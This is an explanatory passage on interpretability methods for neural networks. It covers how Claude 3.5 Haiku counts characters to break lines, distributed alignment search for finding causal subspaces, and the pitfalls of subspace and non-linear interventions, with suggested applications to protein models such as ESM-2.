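*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, contains the clearest case of a network using several directions together. The paper is about how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, where a line should end when the next word would no longer fit. The model has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word, although it receives tokens rather than individual characters. It represents the character count on the curve described earlier, which spans about six dimensions and is divided into ranges by families of features.

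Attention heads then compare the current count with the line width by twisting one curve relative to the other. A circle gives a simplified picture. Suppose each character moves the position by 2 degrees, and a head turns the count c by another 20 degrees before comparing it with the width w. The match between the two is

$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (c + 10 - w)\big)$$

which is highest when ten characters remain. Heads with other offsets respond most at other distances from the end of the line, and together they give the model a precise estimate of the remaining space.

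Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. The word doesn't fit if it is longer than the remaining space, so a straight line in the plane they form separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't, which makes the decision simple. The curve lets the model make precise comparisons.

Interventions support this account. Removing the subspace for character counts mainly damaged the model's ability to predict line breaks, and moving the representation within that subspace changed where the model predicted a break. Gurnee and colleagues also found that inserting certain character sequences, such as a pair of @ signs, could disrupt the count by drawing the attention heads away from the previous line break.

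The edits along manifolds in Llama showed that position on a manifold can affect the output. The line-break study also traced how a model calculates with position. Removing one feature from a family would probably affect only the counts in that feature's range, so even a complete list of single-feature effects could miss the comparison between two curves. The studies described earlier of the tree of life in Evo 2 and the seven-residue repeat in ESM-C did not trace a calculation this way.

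### Exchanging a subspace between two inputs

Group interventions can also target a subspace found without an SAE. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search*, a method for finding the subspace that carries a variable, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher first writes a *causal model*, a small algorithm that might describe how the network solves a task.

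A protein model might predict a zinc-binding residue from two variables, the type of zinc finger and the residue's position within it. The classical type has two cysteines followed by two histidines, while another type has four cysteines. For example, the base protein could have a four-cysteine finger with its third zinc-binding residue hidden, and the source protein a classical finger with its first hidden. The correct answer is cysteine in both.

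The experimenter then exchanges only the part of the activation that represents the type. The causal model now has a classical finger at the third position, so it predicts histidine. If the network also switches to histidine, the exchange can't simply have copied the source's answer, which was cysteine.

Let the columns of Q be k perpendicular directions of length 1. With **x**_b for the base activation and **x**_s for the source, the exchange is

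$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}_b + QQ^{\top}(\mathbf{x}_s - \mathbf{x}_b)$$

Suppose the base activation is (1, 3), the source is (5, 2), and Q contains only the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The exchange gives (2.5, 4.5), whose entries add up to 7, as in the source, but still differ by 2, as in the base. It has changed the sum, which depends on both neurons, without changing the difference.

Training adjusts Q so that the network's output after an exchange matches the causal model's prediction as often as possible. Repeating the search with smaller values of k finds the smallest subspace that still works, which is then tested on new pairs of inputs. If k = 1 is enough for a concept that thirty SAE features share, the spread probably comes from the SAE's dictionary. A concept represented as a position on a circle would need k = 2. A concept that still needs many dimensions, whichever directions the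 search tries, is more likely to be distributed.

None of the studies of protein, DNA and single-cell models discussed above uses distributed alignment search. Contact prediction in ESM-2 would be a natural place to try it, because Nainani and colleagues' pairs of inputs already switch the behaviour on and off. However, two proteins are too few, because a direction in this version of ESM-2 has 1,280 entries and a search on two pairs could easily find a direction that works only for those pairs. The training and test pairs should also come from different protein families.

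### When an exchange can mislead

A single direction may change the output as predicted even though the network does not normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens. Suppose one neuron indicates whether a protein is a kinase, but later layers ignore it. A second neuron would strongly affect the output, but it is always zero in practice. The two neurons' activations are (0, 0) for the base protein, which is not a kinase, and (1, 0) for the source protein, which is.

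Exchanging the diagonal direction turns the base into (0.5, 0.5). This activates the second neuron and changes the output, so the diagonal seems to carry the concept. Exchanging either neuron alone has no effect. The diagonal exchange creates a connection between the two neurons that doesn't exist when the network runs normally.

Distributed alignment search finds a variable using a linear map, which can only rotate and select directions. Curved maps could also capture the curved representations that networks can have. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can align almost any network with any algorithm.

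This is possible because the map can do the computation itself. If every input has a different activation, an unrestricted map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variable and then choose an activation that makes the network produce the predicted answer. In their experiments, such maps reached 100% accuracy on the name task in language models with random weights, even though the models couldn't solve the task. Success with a flexible map is therefore meaningful only if the same method fails on an untrained network. For ESM-2, the shuffled-weight copy that Simon and Zou used would be a suitable control.

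Searching only linear subspaces also has a drawback, because some networks don't store separate items in separate directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. These networks update a single vector as they read, so that vector has to hold the entire sequence.

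The smallest networks stored each position in the sequence at a different order of magnitude, much like decimal digits. The sequence 3, 7, 2 could be stored as the number 3.72 along one direction. Swapping the value along that direction replaces all three items at once, and no smaller subspace contains only the 7. Csordás and colleagues could still predict and replace individual tokens by learning a scale for each position. Larger networks represented the sequence linearly.

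A biological concept could have a simple code based on magnitude even if distributed alignment search finds no small subspace for it. Such a code is less necessary in ESM-2 than in a recurrent network, because ESM-2 keeps a separate vector for every residue. A researcher could test for one by changing the length of an activation vector but not its direction, and seeing whether the network predicts a different concept.
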